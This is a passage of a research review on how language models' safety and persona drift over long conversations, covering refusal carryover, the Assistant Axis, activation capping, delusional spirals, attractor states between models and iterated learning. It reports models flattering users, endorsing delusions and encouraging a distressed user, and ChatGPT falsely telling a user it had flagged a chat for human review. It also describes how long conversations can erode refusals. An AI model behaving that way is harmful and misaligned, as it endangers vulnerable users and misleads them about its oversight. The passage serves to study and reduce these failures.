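The average safe-response rate can decline smoothly even when individual conversations switch suddenly between refusals and non-refusals. With the SORRY-Bench figures, a run of refusals lasts ten turns on average and a run of non-refusals lasts three. The switches come at different turns in different conversations, so the average changes gradually.

A model's earlier replies influence its later ones, so failures to refuse come in clusters. If a model refused 77% of requests and each reply were independent of the earlier ones, a run of failures would last only 1.3 turns on average.

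A small exploratory experiment with Llama-3.1-70B also suggests abrupt change. The model had a standing instruction, such as never to use contractions, and broke it in 21 of 26 long dialogues. In 20 of those, the change looked sudden, most often around turn ten. But the experiment measured the model's internal state only every five turns, so a change spread over three or four turns could have looked like a single jump. All twelve dialogues about safety ended in a violation, so there were no successful ones to compare them with.

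Real conversations may combine gradual and sudden change. An assistant might slowly become more specific about doses before it gives one that a judge model labels unsafe, and a safe-or-unsafe label would make that change look sudden. Switching between two states at the SORRY-Bench rates also can't explain the whole decline in long adversarial conversations, because average safety would settle within about ten turns, whereas Salmani and Lewis found it still falling much later.

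### The first reply compared with the disposition

Two hypothetical models each repeat their previous choice 57% of the time. Otherwise, one refuses 77% of requests and the other refuses 50%. A researcher inserts a refusal as the first reply in half of each model's conversations and an answer in the other half.

At turn two, the planted reply changes the refusal rate by 57 points, while the two models differ by only 12. By turn six, the planted reply changes the rate by only 6 points and the models differ by 25, close to their long-run difference of 27. Carryover of this kind therefore makes a difference in disposition harder to see at the start of a conversation than later. A researcher who planted replies and looked only at turn two would conclude that the first reply mattered far more than the model.

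The first reply can have a longer influence if later turns build on it. A user who gets a number may ask for another, and after six turns the transcript may contain enough similar replies to sustain the pattern, as happened with the stances in Chen's experiment. But by then the pattern depends on the accumulated replies, not just the first, and a cautious model has had several chances to interrupt it.

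Models may also differ in how strongly they tend to repeat their past behaviour. An earlier refusal made Opus 5 more willing to give an opinion and Gemini 3.1 Pro less willing. Under neutral instructions, a record of harmful behaviour affected some models but not others. These responses to past behaviour are part of a model's disposition, and a test that uses only opening requests can't measure them.

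## How the kind of conversation moves a model's persona

Carryover links one reply to the next, but a long conversation can also change the overall character of an assistant's replies. An assistant may start with practical suggestions and then, after a user has spent an hour describing their loneliness, write like a devoted friend. Persona drift is this kind of shift away from the assistant character that developers trained the model to play.

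### The assistant as a character

A network that predicts how a novel or an online argument continues has to learn how many different kinds of people write and behave. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that later training picks out and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. One piece of evidence comes from models that researchers trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests. These models also began to produce text expressing a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This is less surprising if training favoured the kind of character who would sabotage a program than if it only adjusted separate habits. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this idea explains.

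If trained caution is partly a trait of the Assistant, a conversation that brings out a different character could weaken that caution before the user asks for anything harmful. In the Bayesian account, such a conversation would be evidence about which character is speaking.

### A direction toward the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, using five versions of the instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. A judge model filtered out answers in which the model had not taken on the role. The researchers then averaged the model's internal activity over the remaining answers to get one vector per role, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself.

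The role vectors differed mainly along one direction, which ordered the roles in much the same way in all three models. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, and more fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, at the other. The models' ordinary answers lay close to the reviewers' end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

*v* = (average activity as the Assistant) − (average activity across the roles)

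If *h* is the model's average activity during a reply, the dot product ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how close that reply is to the Assistant.

Moving a model's activity along the axis also changes what it writes. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After they pushed its activity away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Pushing models toward the Assistant made them less likely to give harmful replies when a prompt assigned them a villainous role. But the axis only partly describes a model's state. Even together, the main directions that separate the roles accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in the models' activity on a sample of real chats.

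### Four kinds of conversation

Earlier research on persona drift mostly examined characters that a developer assigns. Li and colleagues (2024) found that models moved away from a persona in their system prompt within eight rounds of conversation. They attributed this to "attention decay", in which the model gives those instructions less weight as the conversation gets longer. Lu and colleagues instead studied the default Assistant, which needs no such instructions.

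The researchers simulated conversations in four domains: coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. They invented five users for each domain and gave each user 20 topics, which produced 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. They ran the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each playing the users.

In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI's nature, they drifted much farther. This pattern held for all three models and with every simulated user.

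Different models can drift in the same direction when users talk about the same things. But each model has its own axis and scale, so the positions of Qwen and Llama are not directly comparable, and the shared direction doesn't show that they reach the same endpoint. The averages for later turns include only the conversations that lasted that long.

### What the latest message predicts

To find out what moved the models, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into vectors that represent their meaning, then used each message's vector alone to predict the model's position in its next reply. These predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). Predictions of the change from the model's previous position, based on the same messages, accounted for only 10% of the variation (R² of 0.10).

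This combination is to be expected if a model's position mostly follows the current message. Suppose the position is the pull of the latest message plus random noise, and the message accounts for 65% of the variation in position. People tend to stay on a subject, so suppose also that the pulls of successive messages have a correlation of 0.55. Even though this model has no memory, the latest message then accounts for only 10% of the variation in the change, because the change also depends on the previous message and on the noise in both replies.

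The drift does not look like steady decay with each turn. If it were, coding conversations would have drifted about as far by turn fifteen as conversations about grief, and changing the subject would not have brought a model back. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a change of subject did bring Qwen back. It had taken on the role of an information broker involved in insider trading and was answering unethical requests. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's position returned to the Assistant's usual range. When the user asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

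However, the regressions can't rule out some accumulation. Neither used the model's previous position as a predictor, and many small, noisy pushes in the same direction could produce similar figures. The high R² may also partly reflect differences between domains. For example, a message about a database identifies a conversation in which the model would have stayed close to the Assistant anyway.

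The conversation's history still matters despite these results, because the user's latest message depends on it. In another example, Qwen wrote that it was "not just pattern matching", and the user later repeated the phrase as a conviction. A more guarded reply might have led to a different next message. Initial caution can therefore influence a conversation through the user, even if the model's earlier words have little direct effect.

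The results of Salmani and Lewis and of Chen suggest that earlier messages also matter, not just the latest one. In Chen's experiment, neutral messages didn't change an established stance. But requests for practical help may restore the Assistant persona when neutral small talk doesn't.

### Distance from the Assistant and harmful replies

A drifting persona is not necessarily dangerous. Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test the link between drift and danger. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten harmless questions. In the second, the user asked one of 440 harmful questions.

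The farther a model's first reply was from the Assistant persona, the more often its second reply was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52 across the models, so this distance accounted for about 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Models close to the Assistant rarely gave harmful replies. Farther away, the rate of harmful replies depended a lot on which character the model was playing. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

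These roles came from explicit instructions, not from fifteen turns of emotional conversation. The correlation therefore shows that distance from the Assistant can be a warning sign, but not how much harm gradual drift causes.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to prevent drift, which they call activation capping. At selected layers of the network, it changes the model's activity *h* according to the formula

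*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the model's position is 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If its position is 3, the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and brings the position up to 5. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum, which stays the same however long the conversation gets.

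Lu and colleagues set τ close to the Assistant's average position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful request with a role likely to comply. The cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% (Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%) without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They chose the best setting using these same tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

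The 60% figure is for prompts designed to change the model's persona at once. For gradual drift, the evidence is a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became increasingly isolated after a traumatic experience, and Qwen promised to be with them forever. In another, a user grew attached to Llama and said they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama encouraged them. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap in place, Qwen suggested connecting with other people and Llama recognised signs of serious distress. Real users might have written something else after different replies, so these replays can't show how the whole conversation would have gone. None of the models had reasoning training or was among the most capable of its time.

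### Characters that fade over a hundred rounds

A long conversation can also bring a model back toward its default. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, to seven models. They generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds, cut them off at ten different lengths and added test questions at each cut, so they could ask the same question after a short or a long history.

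At first, the models refused unsafe requests less often when playing a character than when they had none. As the dialogues grew longer, their refusal rate rose toward the rate without a character. The models drifted further out of character when users asked for things like recipes and travel plans than when users interviewed the character about itself, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that practical requests favour the Assistant persona.

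This is convergence from different starting points, but toward the models' own default behaviour. It resembles the earlier case in which the first reply stops affecting the conversation while the model's disposition lasts. Luz de Araujo and colleagues mainly report averages over the seven models, which don't show whether the models' defaults remained different from each other. More refusals were not always an improvement, because in the interview dialogues the models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

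### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

ChatGPT failed over a very long conversation with Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness who came to believe he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula. The conversation took 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts in October 2025 using tools that OpenAI had helped develop to detect such behaviour. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, more than 85% showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

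These figures show how agreeable ChatGPT was, but not whether it became more so over time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, blamed sycophancy in the model behind ChatGPT. If the model was already too agreeable at the start, it may have had little caution to lose. A transcript from one model isn't enough to tell whether the model started with little caution or its persona drifted during the conversation.

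Brooks broke free of the delusion with help from Google's Gemini, which may have helped because it was a different model or because it had not taken part in the conversation. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said that in long conversations chatbots can struggle to recognise that they have wandered into absurd territory and to correct course, according to Longreads' *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* (2025). That would favour the second explanation.

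ChatGPT's replies remained unreliable even after Brooks stopped believing. When he wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this.

Cases this severe seem to be rare. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for this, but the rate was much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

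### Newer models with the same delusional history

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested how five models responded to the same delusional conversation history. A researcher had played a vulnerable user named Lee in a conversation with an early version of GPT-5, which gradually endorsed Lee's belief that reality was a simulation. Nicholls and colleagues gave the models none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all 116, followed by the same test messages. In one message, Lee proposes to stop taking his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored each reply for safety from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written it.

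GPT-4o's average safety score fell from 0.7 with no history to 0.3 after 50 turns, while GPT-5.2 Instant's rose from 1.7 to 2.7 with the same history. The gap between them more than doubled. Claude Opus 4.5 also improved, from 2.0 to 2.8, but Gemini 3 Pro became riskier as the history grew. Grok 4.1 Fast was already the riskiest model with no history.

GPT-5.2 treated Lee's earlier messages as signs that he was unwell. It also discouraged emotional dependence, writing "I should never be the only thing holding you steady". Testing these models with only an opening message would have underestimated both the danger of GPT-4o and the caution of GPT-5.2.

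Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply for each combination of model, history and test message, so individual results are uncertain. Because another model wrote the assistant's side of the history, the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would have let the conversation go that far.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers replayed 589 excerpts, most of them no longer than 20 messages, and had newer models reply to each user message. They scored the new replies but kept the original chatbot replies in the history, so a model's own answers never affected the rest of the conversation.

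When the 350 messages before an excerpt were included, the rate of failure to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Another 100 messages of history raised the rate of relational behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings for the user, by about six percentage points. That estimate accounts for how often the assistant had already behaved this way, so repetition of its earlier behaviour does not fully explain the effect of the longer history.

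Newer models sometimes did worse than older ones. GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in about 50% of cases, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. Relational behaviour was more common in Claude Opus 4.7 (27.0%) than in the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.6%). Across all the models, its rate ranged from 7.1% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 53.4% for Grok 4.20. The labels are imperfect, since the judging method had agreed with human labels only 78% of the time in earlier tests.

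More history made GPT-5.2 safer, but GPT-5.4 showed more delusion-related behaviour as its context grew. One possible reason for the difference is that Nicholls and colleagues started with no conversation history. A first message about living in a simulation could be a philosophical question, and 50 turns of history make it clear that it isn't. Moore and colleagues' excerpts already contained many signs of trouble, so earlier messages may have added more to the pressure to play along than they helped the model recognise the danger.

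### Fifteen models and a thirty-message script

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same sequence of 30 messages. The messages, written as if sent one per day, portray a stressed and isolated man whose odd experiences gradually turn into delusions, some of them about AI. Four trained raters judged when each model began to treat his experiences as a possible mental health problem.

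The three Claude 4.5 models did so between days 3 and 6, and two versions of GPT-5.1 on days 7 and 14. Six other models first did so between days 21 and 26. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did. Most models therefore became more alert as the conversation went on, though this must be partly because the symptoms became more obvious. The differences between models narrowed late in the script but did not disappear. Each model had only one conversation, so the exact days could easily change in a second run.

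Models that recognised the problem did not always encourage the man to distance himself from the chatbot. GPT-5.1 offered support and stayed in the role of helper, but never recommended that he take a break from talking to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended this on 28 of the 30 days, starting on day 3, which Sterna and colleagues consider too early.

In a related finding, *Lost in Delusion* (2026) reports that models often recognized users' distress but failed to act on it. When asked to assess the distress, the tested models rated it as moderate in at least 88% of late turns that involved delusions. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often when the distress came with delusional beliefs, while three smaller open models intervened less often, and two of those hardly ever intervened.

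## Where conversations between models settle

When a user changes the subject from programming to grief and the model's persona drifts, it is hard to tell how much it would have drifted anyway. Conversations between two models avoid this problem because the models write everything after the opening message. Where the conversation goes depends only on the two models, their instructions, the opening and chance, and researchers can rerun it from the same opening as often as they like. If conversations have attractors, they should be easiest to find in these conversations.

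### Debates between copies of the same model

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including zoos, the death penalty and free college. They instructed one side to support a view and the other to oppose it, and opened each debate with a neutral message. Seven models debated other models and copies of themselves. An eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, debated only itself, for ten turns.

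The researchers converted each reply into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then subtracted the average vector for the topic, so that replies about zoos would not stand out just for mentioning animals.

When models debated themselves, different models' replies started out similar, then diverged as each model moved toward its own endpoints. The same pattern appeared when neither side had a position to defend, and when the researchers repeated some of the debates. In one debate, two copies of GPT-4o mini ended by praising each other's commitment. In another, Nemotron repeated slogans word for word, and in a third, Claude Haiku 4.5 interrupted the debate to comment on the pattern it had fallen into.

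So the models' replies as a whole became less alike as they went on, but the models became more alike in how far they agreed with the previous reply. A judge model scored this agreement from −1 to 1. Between the first three turns and the last three, the average rose from −0.12 to 0.36 for Grok 4.1 and from 0.80 to 0.90 for Nemotron. These were the least and most agreeable of the six models with published scores, both early and late. The gap between them narrowed from 0.92 to 0.55, though Nemotron had little room left to rise.

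### How separate the endpoints are

To measure how distinct each model's endpoints were, Ko and Geiping calculated a basin separation score. For model A and the model B whose endpoints are nearest, it is

*S*(A) = (average squared distance between A's endpoints and B's) / (average squared distance of A's endpoints from their own centre)

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the formula can't give a score below 1, because the numerator always equals the denominator plus the average squared distance of B's endpoints from A's centre. Two models with identically scattered endpoints would score about 2.

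Subtracting 1 gives a more informative number, which compares how far B's endpoints and A's own endpoints are from A's centre. It is below 1 for four of the eight models. By this measure, Gemini Flash's endpoints were closer to the centre of Grok 4.1's region than Grok's own endpoints were. This is possible because Grok's endpoints were widely scattered and Gemini's lay close together.

The regions therefore overlap a good deal. When the researchers grouped endpoints by model, the silhouette score, which approaches 1 for compact groups that are far apart, was only 0.07. Even this weak grouping is very unlikely to be due to chance, since random relabelling almost never matched it. Grouping by topic gave a slightly negative score, but the researchers had already subtracted the topic averages, which removed much of what would group replies by topic.

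In five of the eight models, replies on different topics were more scattered at the end of the debates than at the start, so the debates didn't shrink toward a single point for each model. Ko and Geiping call the regions "attractor-like", which seems fair if it means that a model's identity makes some endings more likely. The results don't show that a model reaches the same ending wherever it begins.

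### Unequal pull between different models

When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended no closer. Some similarity is expected, since both participants in a debate are responding to the same points.

Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved toward its partner. Let **s**_A and **s**_B be the endpoints that models A and B reached against themselves, and **m** the endpoint that A reached against B. The pull on A is

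α = (**m** − **s**_A)·(**s**_B − **s**_A) / |**s**_B − **s**_A|²

A value of 0 means that A did not move toward B's usual endpoint, and 1 means that it moved the full distance in that direction. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67, though nano had only one partner. All five of Claude Haiku's partners moved further toward it than it moved toward them. For Qwen 3.5, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

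The pull would usually be above 0 even if partners had no influence. If a model's debate against itself ended somewhere unusual, another debate would probably end somewhere more typical, and the formula counts part of that change as movement toward the partner. This bias is larger for models whose endpoints vary more, such as GPT-4.1 nano. Claude Haiku's endpoints also vary quite a lot, which makes its low score more convincing.

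The partner's influence also showed in the text. Models commented more on the conversation itself when their partner was Claude Haiku than when they debated themselves. In a debate about phones, Claude Haiku asked whether the two sides had tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it, and Gemini Flash Lite then began to write in the same way. When Gemini Flash Lite debated school uniforms with GPT-4o mini, the two models ended up praising each other.

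The models' stances were less predictable than their style. On a questionnaire given after each turn, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutral answers whichever side they had been assigned, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. Without assigned sides, the models settled at different levels of support.

An endpoint measured with one partner may therefore not hold with another, which is a further reason to be cautious about Salmani and Lewis's late safety rates.

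### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known endpoint of this kind is the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, which Anthropic described in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with the model in 2025. It arose in conversations between copies of the model. According to Ko and Geiping, the pattern appeared in more than 90% of these conversations. The copies moved from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a very small vocabulary.

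*Claude Finds God* (2025), an interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, opens with a sample that includes the words "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn". The interviewer, Jake Eaton, compares the state the models reach to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism and describes the process as a feedback loop.

One explanation Ko and Geiping mention is that each copy of the model replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other used. If each reply were 5% warmer than the message before it, the change would be hard to notice in any one reply, but after forty replies the tone would be about seven times as warm. A person who asked for help with a spreadsheet would probably interrupt this process, but a copy of the same model has the same bias and adds to it.

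Language models do not generally settle into this pattern. In Ko and Geiping's debates, other models ended in praise, slogans or formulaic summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to the pattern, with late replies such as "Stillness shared" and "Here", but these come from a single debate chosen as an illustration.

Anthropic's later models may have less of this tendency. *Section 5*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), reports that the model showed less spiritual behaviour than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The result comes from an automated audit of many kinds of behaviour, rather than a test in which two copies are left to talk, and it doesn't suggest that the attractor has gone.

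### Paraphrases that alternate

A single model can also produce a loop if it keeps rewriting its own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The models soon began to alternate between two versions, although the researchers had expected increasingly varied wording. In one example, the description of the US Senate filibuster switched between "a safeguard to prevent" something and "a protection to stop" it.

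The researchers measured how close the texts came to a two-step cycle by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier. The score was 1 minus the average edit distance, which is the share of characters that would have to change. A perfect cycle would score 1. GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B 0.60.

The likely reason is that paraphrasing is reversible. If the second text is a good paraphrase of the first, the first is also a good paraphrase of the second, and models increasingly favour the most probable wordings. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required a paraphrase different from both, it settled into a cycle of three. In the main experiment, they generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable, which encourages repetition. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

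The cycle continued when four different models took turns. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models share an attractor, and this is the clearest case in this section of different models converging. But each meaning to be preserved has its own attractor, so the choice of text matters much more than the choice of model. A sentence about the filibuster ends in a cycle of sentences about the filibuster, and one about cooking would end in a different cycle.

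### Chains that forget their starting point

The reverse can happen when the model's own expectations have more influence on each step. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied a chain of learners in which each one hears some sentences, infers which language they come from and produces new sentences for the next. They proved that, under certain conditions, the influence of the starting sentences disappears as the chain grows, and the probability that a learner speaks a given language approaches the learners' prior, which is the probability they assigned to that language before hearing any sentences.

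The core of the proof is short. Let *h* be a language and *d* the sentences a learner hears. Suppose that, across many chains, the languages already occur as often as the prior *P*(*h*) implies. The next learner then hears *d* with probability *P*(*d*) and picks *h* with probability *P*(*h* | *d*), so by Bayes' rule the chance of picking *h* is

Σ_d *P*(*h* | *d*)*P*(*d*) = Σ_d *P*(*d* | *h*)*P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*)

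Once the distribution reaches the prior, it therefore stays there. If learners can eventually get from any language to any other, and don't cycle through them on a fixed schedule, the prior is the only stable distribution and every chain approaches it.

With two languages, this is the two-state model from earlier in the report, and the same formulas apply. Suppose the prior gives the first language a probability of 0.6, and each learner hears one word, which points to the wrong language 5% of the time. The chance of switching away from the first language is then about 0.08, and the chance of switching to it is about 0.12. Each step shrinks the difference between chains with different starting points by 20%, so 11% of it remains after ten learners. In the long run, the starting text has no effect, and the share of chains using the first language matches the learners' prior, which is 60% here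 and would be 90% if the prior were 0.9.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4, whose weights stayed fixed. In one task, they told it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. The answers seemed to settle after about two rounds for lifespans and eleven for film earnings.

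### When the start still matters

The theorem assumes that all the learners have the same prior, know how the sentences are produced, and choose each language with the probability they assign to it. If they instead always choose the most probable language, the outcome also depends on how much data passes between them.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found a case where this last assumption fails. Zhu and Griffiths had shown GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips, asked it to predict the number of heads in a hundred, and used the answer to generate the next ten flips, repeating this to form a chain. Most chains ended near all heads or all tails, which looked like a prior belief in very biased coins. But a model that just repeats the observed proportion would produce the same pattern, because once ten flips come up all heads, it predicts only heads from then on.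 The probability that such a chain ends in all heads equals its starting share of heads, so a chain that starts with seven heads in ten ends in all heads 70% of the time.

Cui and Yu varied the starting number of heads. GPT-4o mini's final answers followed the starting share, as the copying rule predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached their own distribution, whatever the starting share. On the lifespan question, the starting point did not affect the final answers of any model they tested. Whether the starting point affects the final answers can therefore depend on both the model and the task.

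Learning from more than one speaker also changes the outcome. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) describes a simulation in which each learner heard three utterances that could come from different people. The learners' prior favoured one language by 60 to 40, but the other language took over if fewer than about 45% of the population spoke the favoured one at the start. Learners who heard a mixture tended to choose the majority language, so small majorities grew.

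In Zhu and Griffiths's chains, GPT-4 saw only the latest data, so earlier rounds could affect it only through that data. In an ordinary conversation, the first reply stays in the context alongside all the later ones, so the convergence theorem can't show that the opening of a long conversation stops affecting later replies. If a conversation does behave like such a chain, though, two models with different priors should converge on different results.

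### Must an isolated society of agents become unsafe?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety will erode in any group of agents that keeps learning without outside input, so no group can continuously improve itself, remain completely isolated and stay safe all at once.

In its formal model, each round begins with the agents producing *N* pieces of text. They then retrain on that text alone. Let π\* be the ideal distribution of outputs by human standards of safety, and Θ_t the agents' weights after round *t*. Since nothing from outside enters, the weights can't gain information about π\*:

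*I*(π\*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ *I*(π\*; Θ_t)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The paper then considers rare but important safe behaviours. If a behaviour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each piece of text, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 won't contain it. Retraining then does nothing to preserve it, and the paper assumes that it becomes even rarer. Over many rounds, the agents' outputs move away from π\*.

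Retraining a model on its own output could plausibly make it lose rare behaviours, but the argument doesn't establish that safety must disappear. The inequality allows the information to stay the same, and the paper assumes that missing behaviours decline. It also counts any growing distance from π\* as a loss of safety, but a society that gave the same polite refusal to every request would move far from π\* without doing anything dangerous. The formal result is only that isolated systems "typically" degrade, which is weaker than the "impossible" in the abstract.

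Part of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The paper describes agents that joined an invented lobster religion, praised a call for machine autonomy and added details to a plan for destroying civilisation. However, the researchers selected these examples and give no rates to show whether such posts became more common. The examples also don't show that the agents retrained on one another's posts, as the formal model requires. Some are less alarming than the theory suggests. When one agent posted a secret access key, for example, others joined in the joke but also recommended replacing the key.

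The paper's experiment is closer to its theory. Agents built on Qwen3-8B went through 20 rounds in which they either updated their weights through reinforcement learning or stored summaries of their exchanges in memory. With reinforcement learning, the harmfulness of their replies to attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. With memory, resistance to attacks declined more slowly, but accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell more sharply. These results are evidence of decline, although the agents' replies were already quite harmful at the start. Without a comparison group that received outside feedback, the experiment can't show that isolation caused the decline. Because all the agents were built on one model, it also can't show whether a more cautious model would have declined more slowly.

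A single conversation involves no such retraining, so however far the replies drift, the original disposition is still there for the next conversation.

### What carries over to conversations with people

These findings apply most directly to safety tests with simulated users, since those are also conversations between models. The assistant and the simulated user may each shift the other's style toward its own, which might be why the messages of Salmani and Lewis's simulated users became safer over time. A person with a reason to want a dangerous answer might not change in the same way.

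People also bring in things that two models can't give each other, such as a new problem or a friend's opinion. A model's position on the Assistant Axis closely follows the latest message, so a conversation that regularly receives such material is less likely to fall into the loops that develop between copies.

The risk is greater when a user mainly repeats the model's own ideas back to it, like the simulated user who adopted Qwen's phrase about pattern matching. When two models increasingly agree with each other, the result may be no worse than empty praise. The same tendency could seriously harm someone who believes they have made a world-changing discovery or who plans to stop taking their medication.

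But none of the debates or paraphrasing experiments measured whether a model gives dangerous help. Two models could be equally warm in tone and still differ greatly in how often they refuse to tell a user what dose is lethal. Claude Haiku largely kept its own style in debates with other models about zoos and school uniforms, but that is little evidence of how it would respond to a user who kept asking about sleeping pills.

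## What pulls a conversation back toward safe behaviour

In some conversations, the model returns to safe replies without intervention. In *TAF-MED*, for example, when Grok 4.3's second reply was unsafe, its third was safe about half the time. Developers can intervene by repeating the rules, training the model differently, blocking messages or ending the conversation. How much a model's initial caution matters depends on which they choose.

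The two-state model helps explain why. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of slipping and a 5% chance of recovering, the long-run safe rate was 33%. Either halving the chance of slipping or doubling the chance of recovery raises that rate to 50%, but if recovery is impossible, a lower chance of slipping only delays failure.

### Drift with a restoring force

Dongre and colleagues give the most explicit account of a conversation that drifts and then settles. They measure drift as divergence from a reference model, GPT-4.1. At each turn, both models read the same conversation and assign a probability to each possible next token *y*. If *q_t*(*y*) is the tested model's probability and *p_t*(*y*) is GPT-4.1's, the divergence is

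*D_t* = Σ_y *q_t*(*y*) log[*q_t*(*y*)/*p_t*(*y*)]

It is 0 when the two models agree completely. If GPT-4.1 gives two words equal chances and the tested model gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.37.

The researchers then describe how divergence changes from one turn to the next:

*D_{t+1}* = *D_t* + *g*(*D_t*) + η_t − δ_t

Here *g* is the systematic change, η_t is random variation no larger than ε, and δ_t is the effect of a reminder. If *g* is negative when divergence is high and positive when it is low, it acts as a restoring force. Divergence then moves toward an equilibrium *D*\*, where it stops changing on average. Under these assumptions,

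|*D_t* − *D*\*| ≤ λ^*t*|*D*₀ − *D*\*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

where λ is between 0 and 1 and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. The first part makes the starting difference fade. With λ at 0.8, only 11% of it remains after ten turns. The second part allows for continuing noise.

The bound assumes that a suitable λ exists, so it describes levelling off but doesn't prove that it happens. It also can't be quite right for strong reminders, because if δ̄ is larger than ε, the second part is negative and the bound eventually requires a distance below zero. It makes more sense to say that regular reminders lower *D*\* itself.

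### Estimating the equilibrium

To find the equilibrium from data, Dongre and colleagues fit a straight line to the change at each turn:

*D_{t+1}* − *D_t* = *c* + *kD_t* + noise

The average change is zero when *D* = −*c*/*k*. For Llama-3.1-8B, *c* was 29.2 and *k* was −1.43, which gives an equilibrium of 20.4.

These estimates come from an eight-turn writing task. The model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal tone, while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In some runs, the researchers restated the original rules at turns three and six.

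| Model | Slope *k*, no reminders | Equilibrium | Slope *k*, reminders | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
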